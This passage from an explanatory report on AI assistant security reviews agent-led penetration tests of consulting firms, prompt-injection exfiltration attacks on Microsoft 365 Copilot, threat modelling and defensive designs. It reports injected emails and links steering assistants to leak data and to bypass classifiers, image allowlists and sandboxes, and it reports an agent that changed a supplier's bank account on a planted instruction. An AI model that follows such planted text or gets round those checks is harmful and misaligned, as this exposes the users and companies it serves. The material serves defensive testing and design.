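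The date the flaws appeared is not public, so it is unclear whether the testers failed in 2023. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the problem for more than two years. Lilli had been running that long, but CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the tool had recently been updated, so the flaws were quite possibly recent.

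A third possibility is that the faulty endpoint may have existed at launch but been out of outsiders' reach, in which case a tester might reasonably have rated it a minor problem. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from an unverified comment in the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*. The anonymous commenter, who claimed inside knowledge, recalled that at least a year earlier, employees could reach Lilli only through the firm's private network, and said McKinsey required an outside penetration test even for a launch to a small group.

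The lesson for McKinsey differs in each case. If the flaw was in the 2023 code, the launch test was too shallow. If an update introduced it, McKinsey needed to test its updates better. If someone opened a private tool to the internet, that decision should have triggered a new review even though the code had not changed. The code's version history and a record of network settings would probably show which case occurred.

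It is also unclear how long the exposure lasted in the other two cases. CodeWall guesses that Bain's password had been public for months, and it gives no starting date for BCG's open endpoint.

### Yearly tests and continuous ones

CodeWall argues that companies typically run penetration tests once or twice a year, that the tests take weeks to arrange and carry out, and that the report is already partly out of date when it arrives because the software keeps changing.

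CodeWall also sells an alternative to annual testing. Its product page, *AI-Powered Pentesting*, uses the slogan "Test Continuously, Not Annually", and all three disclosures end with an invitation to prospective customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee, so the publicity must have been valuable. Investors are interested in this market too. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) reported in March that RunSybil, which sells similar agents, had raised $40 million.

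CodeWall is right about the pace of change. At Redbox's release rate, a yearly test would have covered at most about one version in fifty.

But CodeWall can't use the same flaw in Lilli to argue both that earlier testers missed it and that more frequent testing was needed. If the flaw survived more than two years of testing, as Price says, the tests didn't cover the right places, and repeating them more often would not have helped. More frequent tests might have caught the flaw if it was recent, but then the earlier testers had not missed anything.

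The BCG and Bain cases are better evidence for frequent testing, though not necessarily for testing by an AI agent. CodeWall itself says that a routine security review should catch an open endpoint like BCG's and that any scanner could have flagged Bain's password. A simple automatic check on every release would probably have caught both flaws. At Bain, the agent was more useful after it got in, when it worked out how an intruder could create new accounts and keep access even after the firm changed the password.

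CodeWall reports successes at three firms, but its success rate is unclear because these posts don't say how many targets its agent tested without finding anything. It also picked BCG and Bain because it expected them to have the same weaknesses as McKinsey. CodeWall somewhat overstates the agent's autonomy as well. It says the agent itself suggested McKinsey, but Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies. Kiledjian doubts that CodeWall has shown it gained full access to the database within two hours, because this kind of extraction is usually slow.

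The agent's main advantage is its low cost. The attack on Lilli used $20 worth of model output, by Price's account. Even at a hundred times that cost, a large company could afford to run such an agent before launch and after every major change. It should do this as well as hiring people who know the system, because an agent that searches public endpoints for holes does not test whether the assistant will obey an instruction hidden in a haulier's email.

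### Did the disclosure policies permit the attacks?

None of the three firms had hired CodeWall. CodeWall relied on their disclosure policies, in which companies tell outside researchers how to look for flaws and report them. Price told The Stack that CodeWall believes McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization" for tests within its guidelines. He added that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date.

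Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not give blanket permission to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed whether Lilli was within its scope. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also calls the point debatable. DHInsights sides with CodeWall and treats the attack as part of McKinsey's programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive vulnerability reports. But that programme covers "designated" systems, and DHInsights does not show that Lilli was one of them. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each company's policy sets the scope.

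McKinsey did not accuse CodeWall of anything in its statement, but the phrase "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" implies that CodeWall was unauthorized. One word in a press statement is weak evidence, though McKinsey also did not say that it had invited the test.

BCG's terms show how narrow this kind of permission can be. In its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use*, as of September 2026, BCG promises not to sue or report researchers for accessing its systems "without authorization", provided they follow all the rules. They must stop testing as soon as they find a flaw, and they may not access personal data or any third party's data. CodeWall's detailed inventory of licensed data and named employees is hard to reconcile with those rules. However, the terms may have been different in March, and BCG gave feedback on drafts of the post over a week.

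By CodeWall's own timeline, its agent identified critical flaws at Bain on 12 March, but CodeWall did not email Bain until 17 March. The password stayed in public code in the meantime. CodeWall had told McKinsey within a day and BCG on the same day, so it could evidently have told Bain sooner.

The law on agents that exceed their authority is also unsettled. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether a company could be liable under the main US computer-crime statute when an autonomous agent breaks into a computer system.

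An organisation that runs such an agent on its own assistant can give permission itself, at least for the parts it owns. It still needs to set written limits, including which systems the agent may attack, whether it may write to a live database, and how many real records it may open before stopping. Testing a copy filled with invented data avoids most of the danger, but the copy may not reproduce the live system's mistakes, such as an endpoint that someone has opened to the internet.

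## Leaks through the assistant itself

Since 2025, security firms have published a series of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant used an employee's own access to find confidential data and send it out. The attackers triggered this by putting text where Copilot would process it, such as in an email or behind a link. They didn't need an account or a flaw in a login page.

### EchoLeak, the first of the series

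The startup Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public that June, after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outsider first sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieves the email along with genuine material. Copilot then follows the instructions and puts sensitive information from the prompt into the address of an image. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the information out. The attack is called zero-click because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

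The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it did not flag this email, which read like advice to a human colleague. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link or an image. The chat page also had an allowlist of domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service relayed the data by fetching an outside address on request.

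The search could also have stopped the attack, since Chang and colleagues found that crude planted text rarely gets retrieved. Aim's researchers wrote a long email that touched on many topics employees ask about. The search retrieved it in their demonstration, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this the first real-world attack of its kind on a production system. "Real-world" means that the attack worked on a live product, not that criminals used it.

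### Three more names, and five more routes

The table sets EchoLeak beside the later attacks. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, while the others affected the business version.

| Attack, and when it became public | Input path | Way out | Defence that failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | An image address, relayed by Teams | Injection classifier, link filter, image allowlist | May 2025, by one report |
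| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link to Copilot's search page | An image address, relayed by Bing | Clean-up of the answer, image allowlist | Early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | A link, and a web page that wrote to stored memory | Copilot's own web fetching | The step in which the user confirms a pre-filled question | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | An unread email | An image address, relayed by Bing | Injection protections, image allowlist | 15 November 2026 |
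| ReLeak | An unread email | A link inside a file that Copilot created | Injection protections | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak | An unread email | Code that Copilot ran | Injection protections, network isolation | 17 September 2026 |

The May date for EchoLeak comes from Techwormom's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Data Exposed*, which is a weak source, but the date is consistent with the June disclosure. Microsoft recorded SearchLeak in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June, eleven days before the researchers published. The ReLeak dates come from Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026).

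### Links, web pages and documents as ways in

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required one click on a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so the usual phishing filters were unlikely to block it. The link also contained text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot followed that text as instructions instead of searching for it.

Varonis, a data security company, had already found this weakness in Copilot Personal, in an attack called Reprompt. It was surprised to find it in the business version too, which supposedly had stronger safeguards. Buyers could reasonably have expected those safeguards to prevent the attack.

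Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack that started with a link. Normally, a link can fill in a question for Copilot Personal, but the user still has to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the link removed that step. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a question by itself and followed up on each refusal until Copilot named the setting and explained the protections around it. A tester can try the same on an internal assistant, which may disclose more about how it was built than its operator wants.

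The other half of CoSnitch used Copilot's memory. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to the assistant's stored notes. The summary looked normal, but the instruction applied to every later conversation until the user deleted it. The usual steps after a break-in, such as changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device, did not remove it.

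This problem affects businesses as well, because employees can connect work accounts to a personal assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot has a memory of its own. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an independent researcher's attacks on both products, including one on the business version that combined persistent memory with data theft. Microsoft has fixed those flaws too.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows how an attacker can gain a live channel into an employee's Copilot session after the employee asks about a malicious file. The attacker can read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to write the whole request in advance without knowing what Copilot would find. A live channel lets an attacker search the company's data as a curious employee would, which probably makes each successful attack much more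 damaging.

### More features, more ways out

The EchoLeak team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* on 3 December (Simonovich, 2026). As before, an email sat unread in the mailbox until an ordinary request brought it into the prompt, but the number of things Copilot could do afterwards had changed.

The assistant could create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, so the researchers had it save one containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and followed the link. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report, that in tests the data leaked one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.

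Copilot could also write and run code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such sandboxes neither send nor receive network traffic, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) advises developers to note that a documented block failed. A reviewer who had accepted the documentation as evidence would have approved this feature. The same code tool is available in assistants that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, although Antipov adds that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

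The remaining ReLeak route ran through Bing, as SearchLeak had. Bing's domains were on the image allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis then used Bing as a relay, Microsoft fixed that in early June 2026, and by 20 August Cato had reported another way to relay data through Bing. After SearchLeak, Varonis had recommended checking allowlists for any domain that fetches user-supplied addresses. This is good advice for anyone building an assistant, because a trusted domain may forward data to an untrusted one.

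Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from saying this, but the criticism seems fair when applied to input. An email from a stranger got instructions past Microsoft's injection protections in 2025, and another did in 2026. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so it is more useful to ask how much an injected instruction can do, and the new features had increased that.

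### Why permission checks did not stop these attacks

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short note on Ravia's post, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack.

A workplace assistant is of little use if it can't open company files, and it can't summarise a customer's email without processing text from outsiders. Because both abilities are hard to give up, the remaining option is to restrict how the assistant can send data out. An organisation can forbid images from outside addresses, cut the assistant's access to the web, or require an employee to approve each message before it goes. Employees would lose some convenience, but much less than if the assistant stopped reading their mail.

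Permission checks don't stop an instruction in the haulier's email, because the assistant follows it with the buyer's own access. She may open rival hauliers' contracts, so an instruction to retrieve their prices passes every check. Ravia calls this a scope violation. He argues that text from outside the company should not be able to direct what happens to data from inside it, even when the user has a right to both. By that standard, testers have found a flaw if a sentence written by an outsider changes which internal files the assistant opens or where it sends their contents, even if no data got out that time.

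### Small weaknesses that add up

SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, and Varonis says each "might seem manageable" on its own. The link put text into a search box, as many links do. The answer page briefly displayed an outside image before a clean-up step turned it into harmless text. Bing fetched a picture from an address it received, which is how searching by image works.

If three testers had each examined one of these parts, each could have passed it or filed a minor finding without being careless. The person testing the link might have reported that a stranger could choose an employee's search terms, which sounds like a nuisance. The person testing the answer page would probably have looked at the finished answer, where the clean-up had worked. The person testing Bing might not have known that Copilot's page trusted it.

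By contrast, Varonis considers each of CoSnitch's flaws serious on its own. A tester who found only the memory flaw would have had good reason to delay a launch.

Combining several imperfect defences helps much less against a skilled attacker than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If each of three defences stops 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in a thousand, gets through. That calculation assumes that failures are random, but the EchoLeak team worked on one defence until it had a reliable way past, then moved to the next, so the combined attack could work nearly every time. Layers still help because they take time and skill to get past.

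Testers can check the whole leak route with harmless data. They plant an email containing instructions for the assistant to send an invented code word to a server they control, ask the assistant an ordinary question from an employee's account, and watch the server. If the code word arrives, the test has found a leak, whatever the chat page displays.

The published attacks suggest how to run such a test. Testers should record network requests while the answer is still appearing, because in SearchLeak the data left before the clean-up ran. They should leave the server listening after the conversation ends, because the delay in ReLeak was up to eight minutes. They should also repeat requests within a conversation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes an attack in which a safeguard removed the secret from an outgoing address on the first attempt but not the second, so a tester who tried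 once would have recorded a pass. Testers should also vary the wording of the planted text, since a classifier that catches an obvious version may miss one that sounds like a colleague.

When such a test leaks nothing, it helps to know where the attempt stopped. If the search never retrieved the email, the testers can put its text directly into the prompt and continue from there.

Like CodeWall, Cato's researchers used AI agents for much of this work. People directed the agents, which wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

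### Severity ratings

Published severity ratings for SearchLeak range from 6.5 to 10, partly because reports mix two scales. CVSS, the standard industry score, runs from 0 to 10 and is based on fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account. Microsoft also assigns its own severity label, and it labeled SearchLeak "critical". STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists that label beside a CVSS score of 7.5, which is only "high" on the CVSS scale.

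Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains why the flaw's two main CVSS scores differ. Microsoft scored it at 6.5 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database assumed no click and scored it at 7.5. For a flaw of this type, CVSS adds a score for impact to a score for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The impact score is 3.6 either way. Needing a click changes one factor in the second score from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers that score from about 3.9 to 2.8. The totals are 7.48 and 6.43, which CVSS always rounds up, giving 7.5 and 6.5.

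The 6.5 score looks more accurate, since Varonis itself describes a one-click attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10, which conflicts with Microsoft's own score.

EchoLeak also has two severity scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.3, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5. Both scores are for an attack that requires no action from the victim. The higher score includes damage beyond the flawed component, which seems right for an assistant that can open a whole mailbox. Of the ReLeak flaws, only the code-running one had a public score when Cato published, and Microsoft had raised that score from 7.4 to 8.6.

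These numbers are a poor guide to how much any one company stood to lose, because the standard scores don't reflect how many files a typical employee can open.

### Did anyone use these attacks?

There are no known victims of the four named attacks. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no attacks using ReLeak. Faisal's introduction attributes to Microsoft a statement that ReLeak affected no customers, but the article itself reports only Cato's statement. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" for both EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

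Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than an outsider's would be. The stolen data would have passed through a Teams server, so Microsoft could have looked for it if it had kept the logs. Customers would have had more trouble detecting a theft, because an image request to a Microsoft domain looks like normal traffic. The absence of customer reports is therefore only weak evidence that no data was stolen, though I don't think it suggests hidden thefts either.

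### Other suppliers' assistants

The pattern extends beyond Microsoft. Willison wrote in June 2025 that similar attacks had already turned up in "a dozen different products". Varonis has since reported RovoBlast, an attack that made Atlassian's assistant leak data after one click. That assistant can connect to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack as well as Atlassian's own tools, so a flaw in one supplier's product can expose files that a company keeps with another.

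This is good evidence that the weakness is general, but little evidence of how common it is. Copilot's list of known flaws is long partly because many researchers examine it and publish the attacks that work. Weeks of failed attempts on Copilot or a competitor go unpublished, so the list can't be used to rank suppliers by safety.

### What buyers and builders can take from Copilot

These attacks worked even though Microsoft runs a large AI red team. The number of flaws the team caught before release is not public, so the attacks don't show that its testing is useless. But a smaller organisation should not expect a few weeks of testing to find every route. It should also plan for the assistant to follow a hostile instruction at some point, and limit what the assistant can access and send.

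A company that buys Copilot can't repair the answer page or the sandbox. Ravia says that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft makes the repairs on its own servers. It says in one notice that it publishes these records for transparency after fixing the flaw, and that customers don't need to do anything. Customers therefore usually learn of a flaw only after it is fixed. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch after it was reported. It took four to seven weeks to fix ReLeak's code-running flaw and roughly three months to fix the other two flaws.

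The buyer controls which files the assistant can search, which outside services it connects to, and who gets a licence, so those are the settings to test before launch.

A company that builds its own assistant can change every part of it, but it also has to find the flaws itself, because few outside researchers will ever examine the tool. A year with no reported flaws may only mean that nobody looked for them.

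### Leaks that need no attacker

An assistant can also expose confidential data while working as designed, as with the salary folder shared by mistake. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes the usual causes: document libraries that too many people can open, abandoned project sites, and old links shared with outsiders. Many small teams planned to clean these up after introducing Copilot. Collab365 rightly argues that SearchLeak made the cleanup more urgent, since an attacker who controls the assistant can reach whatever the employee can. Narrower permissions limit the damage from both attacks and innocent questions.

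Confidentiality labels can fail even when permissions work. A permission determines who may open a file, while a label can add further rules, such as one that keeps an assistant away from a document its owner may open. In early 2026, a fault in Copilot led it to summarise emails labelled confidential. A test of permissions alone would have missed the fault, because employees were entitled to open their own mail. Testers need labelled items in each place the assistant searches, such as the inbox, sent mail, drafts, attachments and shared folders, because a rule may work in one and fail in another.

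The most difficult leaks come from combining files. Suppose the buyer can see that the head of personnel has met an employment lawyer four times, that someone has asked for a valuation of the northern depot, and that next year's cleaning budget leaves the depot out. If she asks the assistant what is planned for the depot, it may answer that the company seems to be closing it. She was allowed to see each item, but not to know about the closure. She could have worked it out by hand, but only if she had already suspected something and spent an afternoon searching.

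### Testing with several job roles and planted documents

Organisations can look for these leaks by planting marker documents and asking the assistant about them from accounts for different job roles. Each marker contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as a project with an odd budget figure. If that figure turns up in an answer, it must have come from the marker.

For the buyer's company, the plan might look like this:

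| Marker document | Buyer | Personnel manager | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage contract with an invented penalty clause | Should get the answer | Should not | Should not |
| Pay review with an invented bonus | Should not | Should get the answer | Should not |
| Staff handbook page with an invented holiday rule | Should get the answer | Should get the answer | Should get the answer |
| Email to the buyer, labelled off limits to the assistant | Should not, though she can open it | Should not | Should not |

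The test accounts should have the same group memberships as real employees. Testers' own accounts often have unusual rights, so tests run from them can overstate or understate the leaks. Testers should put the markers in existing folders so that they inherit the folders' permissions. If testers set each marker's permissions by hand, the test only checks whether they set them correctly.

The cells where someone should get the answer matter as much as those where they shouldn't. If the personnel manager can't find the invented bonus, the index may not include the document yet, so the contractor's failure to find it isn't evidence that the access restrictions work.

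Testers should ask each question in several ways, because the model may refuse a direct request but answer a casual one. Where possible, they should also check the passages the search returned. If the pay review reached the contractor's prompt but the model left it out of the answer, the permission filter has still failed, and another wording may reveal the figure.

Permission errors usually repeat, so one question can reveal them. Leaks that depend on how the model words its answer appear only some of the time, so a test can miss them. If a leak occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 questions, that is about 5%. So 300 clean answers make a leak rate above 1% unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate of one in a thousand. Employees at a company of 5,000 could ask a thousand such questions in a day.

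Markers test only the folders where someone thought to put them, so they almost always miss a forgotten project site. Testers can partly make up for this by logging in as the least privileged employee, asking what a nosy colleague would ask about pay, redundancies, passwords and complaints, and checking every real document that comes back. Since they may find genuine secrets, they need to agree beforehand on who may see the results.

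To test for leaks from combined files, testers can invent a secret, such as the closure of a nonexistent depot, scatter pieces of it across documents that the buyer may open, and see whether the assistant puts them together. They can't test every combination, because even 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. It is more practical to choose the few secrets that would do the most harm, work out which ordinary files hint at them, and restrict the most revealing file or remove it from the assistant's index.

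## Threat modelling and the paths it exposes

Threat modelling identifies attack paths through analysis, before testing begins. For an internal assistant, the team works out whose text reaches the model and what that text could make the assistant do. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the method to asking what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

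### Five steps for an invented firm

Suppose a 600-person consulting firm has an assistant that searches client project files and a staff wiki, reads the user's mail, opens web pages, sends email, and saves notes between conversations. It can also pass questions to a second assistant, which has access to the partners' files on bids and pay.

1. **Draw the data flows.** The UK Health Security Agency requires a diagram of components, data stores, outside parties, trust boundaries and types of data, as UKHSA's *Threat modelling deliverables* sets out. UK Government's *Performing threat modelling* suggests workshops with the people who know the system, taking a few components at a time. Microsoft advises teams to draw the system as it actually runs, including how the application assembles each prompt. For this firm, the most important arrows are the ones that end in the prompt.
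2. **Mark where trust changes.** A trust boundary is a line where data passes from one party's control to another's. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* explains that data crossing one may need checking or blocking. Email is easy to get wrong. A client's message crosses a boundary when it arrives, but then sits in the firm's mail store beside internal messages, so a team that draws one line around the company network will count it as trusted. It is safer to mark text by its author than by where it is stored.
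3. **List who can write to each input path.** This includes indirect writers, such as a client's supplier whose report the client forwards.
4. **List the data and actions in reach.** OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests looking for the most serious thing an agent can complete before someone or something independent has to make a decision. If the firm's assistant can send mail without approval, that might be emailing one client's bid to a rival.
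5. **Decide what to block, test or accept.** Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response, because multiplying the two makes rare disasters look negligible. If each of the 600 employees asks 20 questions a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about every 83 working days. Attackers also choose their inputs, so they don't have to wait for chance.

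The completed table might look like this:

| Input path | Who can write there | Data in reach | Way out | Test that would cover it | Control that limits damage | Would a chat-box red team cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | Any employee, or someone with a stolen account | Whatever that account can open | The answer | Ask for other teams' files from several job roles | Permission check before retrieval | Yes |
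| Link with a pre-filled question | Anyone who can get an employee to click | The employee's mail and files | An image in the answer | Click test links and record network requests | User must press Enter; no outside images | No |
| Incoming email | Anyone | The employee's mail and files | An image, a link or a sent message | Email a planted instruction from outside, then ask an ordinary question | Approval before sending to outsiders | No |
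| Client's file | The client and its suppliers | Other clients' files that the consultant may open | The same as for email | Plant an instruction in a test project | Search one project at a time | No |
| Staff wiki | Any employee | Files of a more senior reader | An internal message | Edit a page as a junior, then ask as a partner | Approval before sending private data, even internally | No |
| Web page | The site's owner | Anything already in the conversation | The address of the next page requested | Have the assistant read a test page | Fetch only addresses the user typed or a search returned | No |
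| Saved notes | The assistant, after reading anyone's text | Everything in later conversations | Any of the above | Start a new conversation after each planted text | User approves each note | No |
| System prompt store | Administrators, or an intruder in the database | Every user's conversations | Any of the above, plus wrong advice | Try to edit the prompt from an ordinary account | Read-only access for the application | No |
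| Partners' assistant | Any employee, through the first assistant | Bids and pay | A relayed answer | Ask as a junior for facts found only there | Check the original user's rights | Partly |

A red team that only types into the chat box covers the first row and perhaps some of the last. It leaves the other seven untested, including four that outsiders can write to directly.

The last row is easy to miss because the junior employee has no access to the second assistant. *GreyZone* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in Clawith, a system for office collaboration. An ordinary member could not find or contact a private assistant that held a management-only memo, but the group's assistant could. When a request came through the group's assistant, the private assistant read the memo, including the warning about who could see it, and returned the bid ceiling, the deadline and a contact.

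Once the table is complete, the firm can decide how to handle each row. It might block outside images everywhere, because few people would miss them, and test the email row before launch. It might accept the risk that a client's document could distort the assistant's summary of it, provided consultants still read important documents themselves.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL fix

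Most entries in the control column limit what the assistant can do, and few are meant to keep hostile text out. David C's comparison with SQL injection explains why.

A language model can't receive commands separately from a visitor's text, as a database can. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application, the model may follow it as if the recruiter had written it. He is wary of defences that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword those phrases.

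In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C worries that the name leads people to expect a similar fix.

SQL injection took a long time to decline, even though a fix existed. Attacks peaked around 2010, after roughly a decade, and David C says they are now rare on websites. CodeWall still found the flaw in Lilli and Pyxis in 2026.

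David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person asking and mistakenly uses it on that person's behalf. Programmers can fix this in ordinary software, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, using safeguards in ordinary code that do not depend on the model's judgement. A language model may be unsuitable if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

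He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the consulting firm's assistant could read a client's email but could not then open another client's files. It also could not search the firm's own files to draft a reply, so applying the rule strictly would make the assistant much less useful.

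*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Recent models have made this less obvious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of the company's coding assistant, run with an automatic check on each of the assistant's actions. The evaluators ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against each of three models, and no attack succeeded. However, they had optimised the attacks against an older model, so the result is little evidence of how the models would withstand an attacker who adapts to the model in use. The result is a good reason to choose a resistant model, but it does not justify giving that model unlimited access.

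### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls his three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He advises users to avoid the combination rather than rely on products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. If a filter catches 95% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 14 different emails has about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%).

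Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only with human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it covers damage as well as theft. For example, an agent that follows an instruction to delete a project folder sends no data out, but it can still destroy a consultant's work.

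Meta allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. The firm's assistant could research a company on the web, then lose its outside connections when it opens the client's files. The consultant would have to start a new conversation to look up anything else online. This is a modest inconvenience, and it would prevent the assistant from leaking the client's data through the web.

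Both rules normally apply to one agent at a time, which is a weakness when agents work together. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay suppliers. One read incoming email and had no other access. The others checked invoices, coordinated the work, approved payments and made them. Each agent followed the Rule of Two on its own, but text from the inbox could reach the other four through handoffs and a shared ledger, and all four had private data and the power to act.

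Alhindi then tested the team with a malicious email that contained a genuine invoice and a note asking to change the bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the supplier's account in 7 of them. No money went to the attacker because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to whatever account was then on file.

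The fix was to replace the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. A parser works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it would not help a consultant who wants a summary of a client's complaint.

Shostack is wary of modelling ever larger systems, since each team can act on only part of what it finds. That is a fair concern about meetings, but the danger in Alhindi's test came from the connections between agents, so someone has to examine the agents together. A firm can keep this manageable by tracing only the paths that outside text can take.

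### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. This design suits a help desk that sends people to the right settings page, but it can't summarise anything.

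Two of the other designs suit an email assistant better. In the first, the model makes a plan before it reads any outside text. If a consultant asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can still change what the email says.

The second design uses two models. A privileged model chooses the actions and has tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It returns its result under a label, such as "draft reply", and ordinary software inserts the words when the email goes out. The privileged model never reads the draft, so instructions in the draft can't reach it.

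Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think neither design would make an email assistant much less useful, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions it takes. This is true of sending a schedule, but less so of another of their examples, where the user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants. The sender's email then determines what the assistant looks for, and a hidden instruction could make it look for more and conceal the result in the reply using invisible characters.

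Another approach tracks the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. As *SPA* (2026) explains, FIDES combines the labels of all the data the planning model has received and checks each tool call against the combined label. If the firm's assistant has read a confidential contract and a stranger's email, the conversation counts as both confidential and untrusted. A fixed rule can then block a message to an outside address, no matter how persuasive the email was.

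The drawback is that one stranger's email can restrict the rest of the conversation. FIDES can reduce this by storing outside text in variables and having a quarantined model extract only what the task needs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model design differently, by letting the model that reads untrusted text keep any tools the labels still permit.

### When the assistant needs all three

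The consulting firm wants its assistant to read clients' emails, search confidential files and send replies. This combination breaks the Rule of Two, but it is also much of the reason for having the assistant. The firm can require human approval, narrow the assistant's access or block routes by which data could leave.

People are poor at approving an AI tool's actions when they have to do it all day. In one study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

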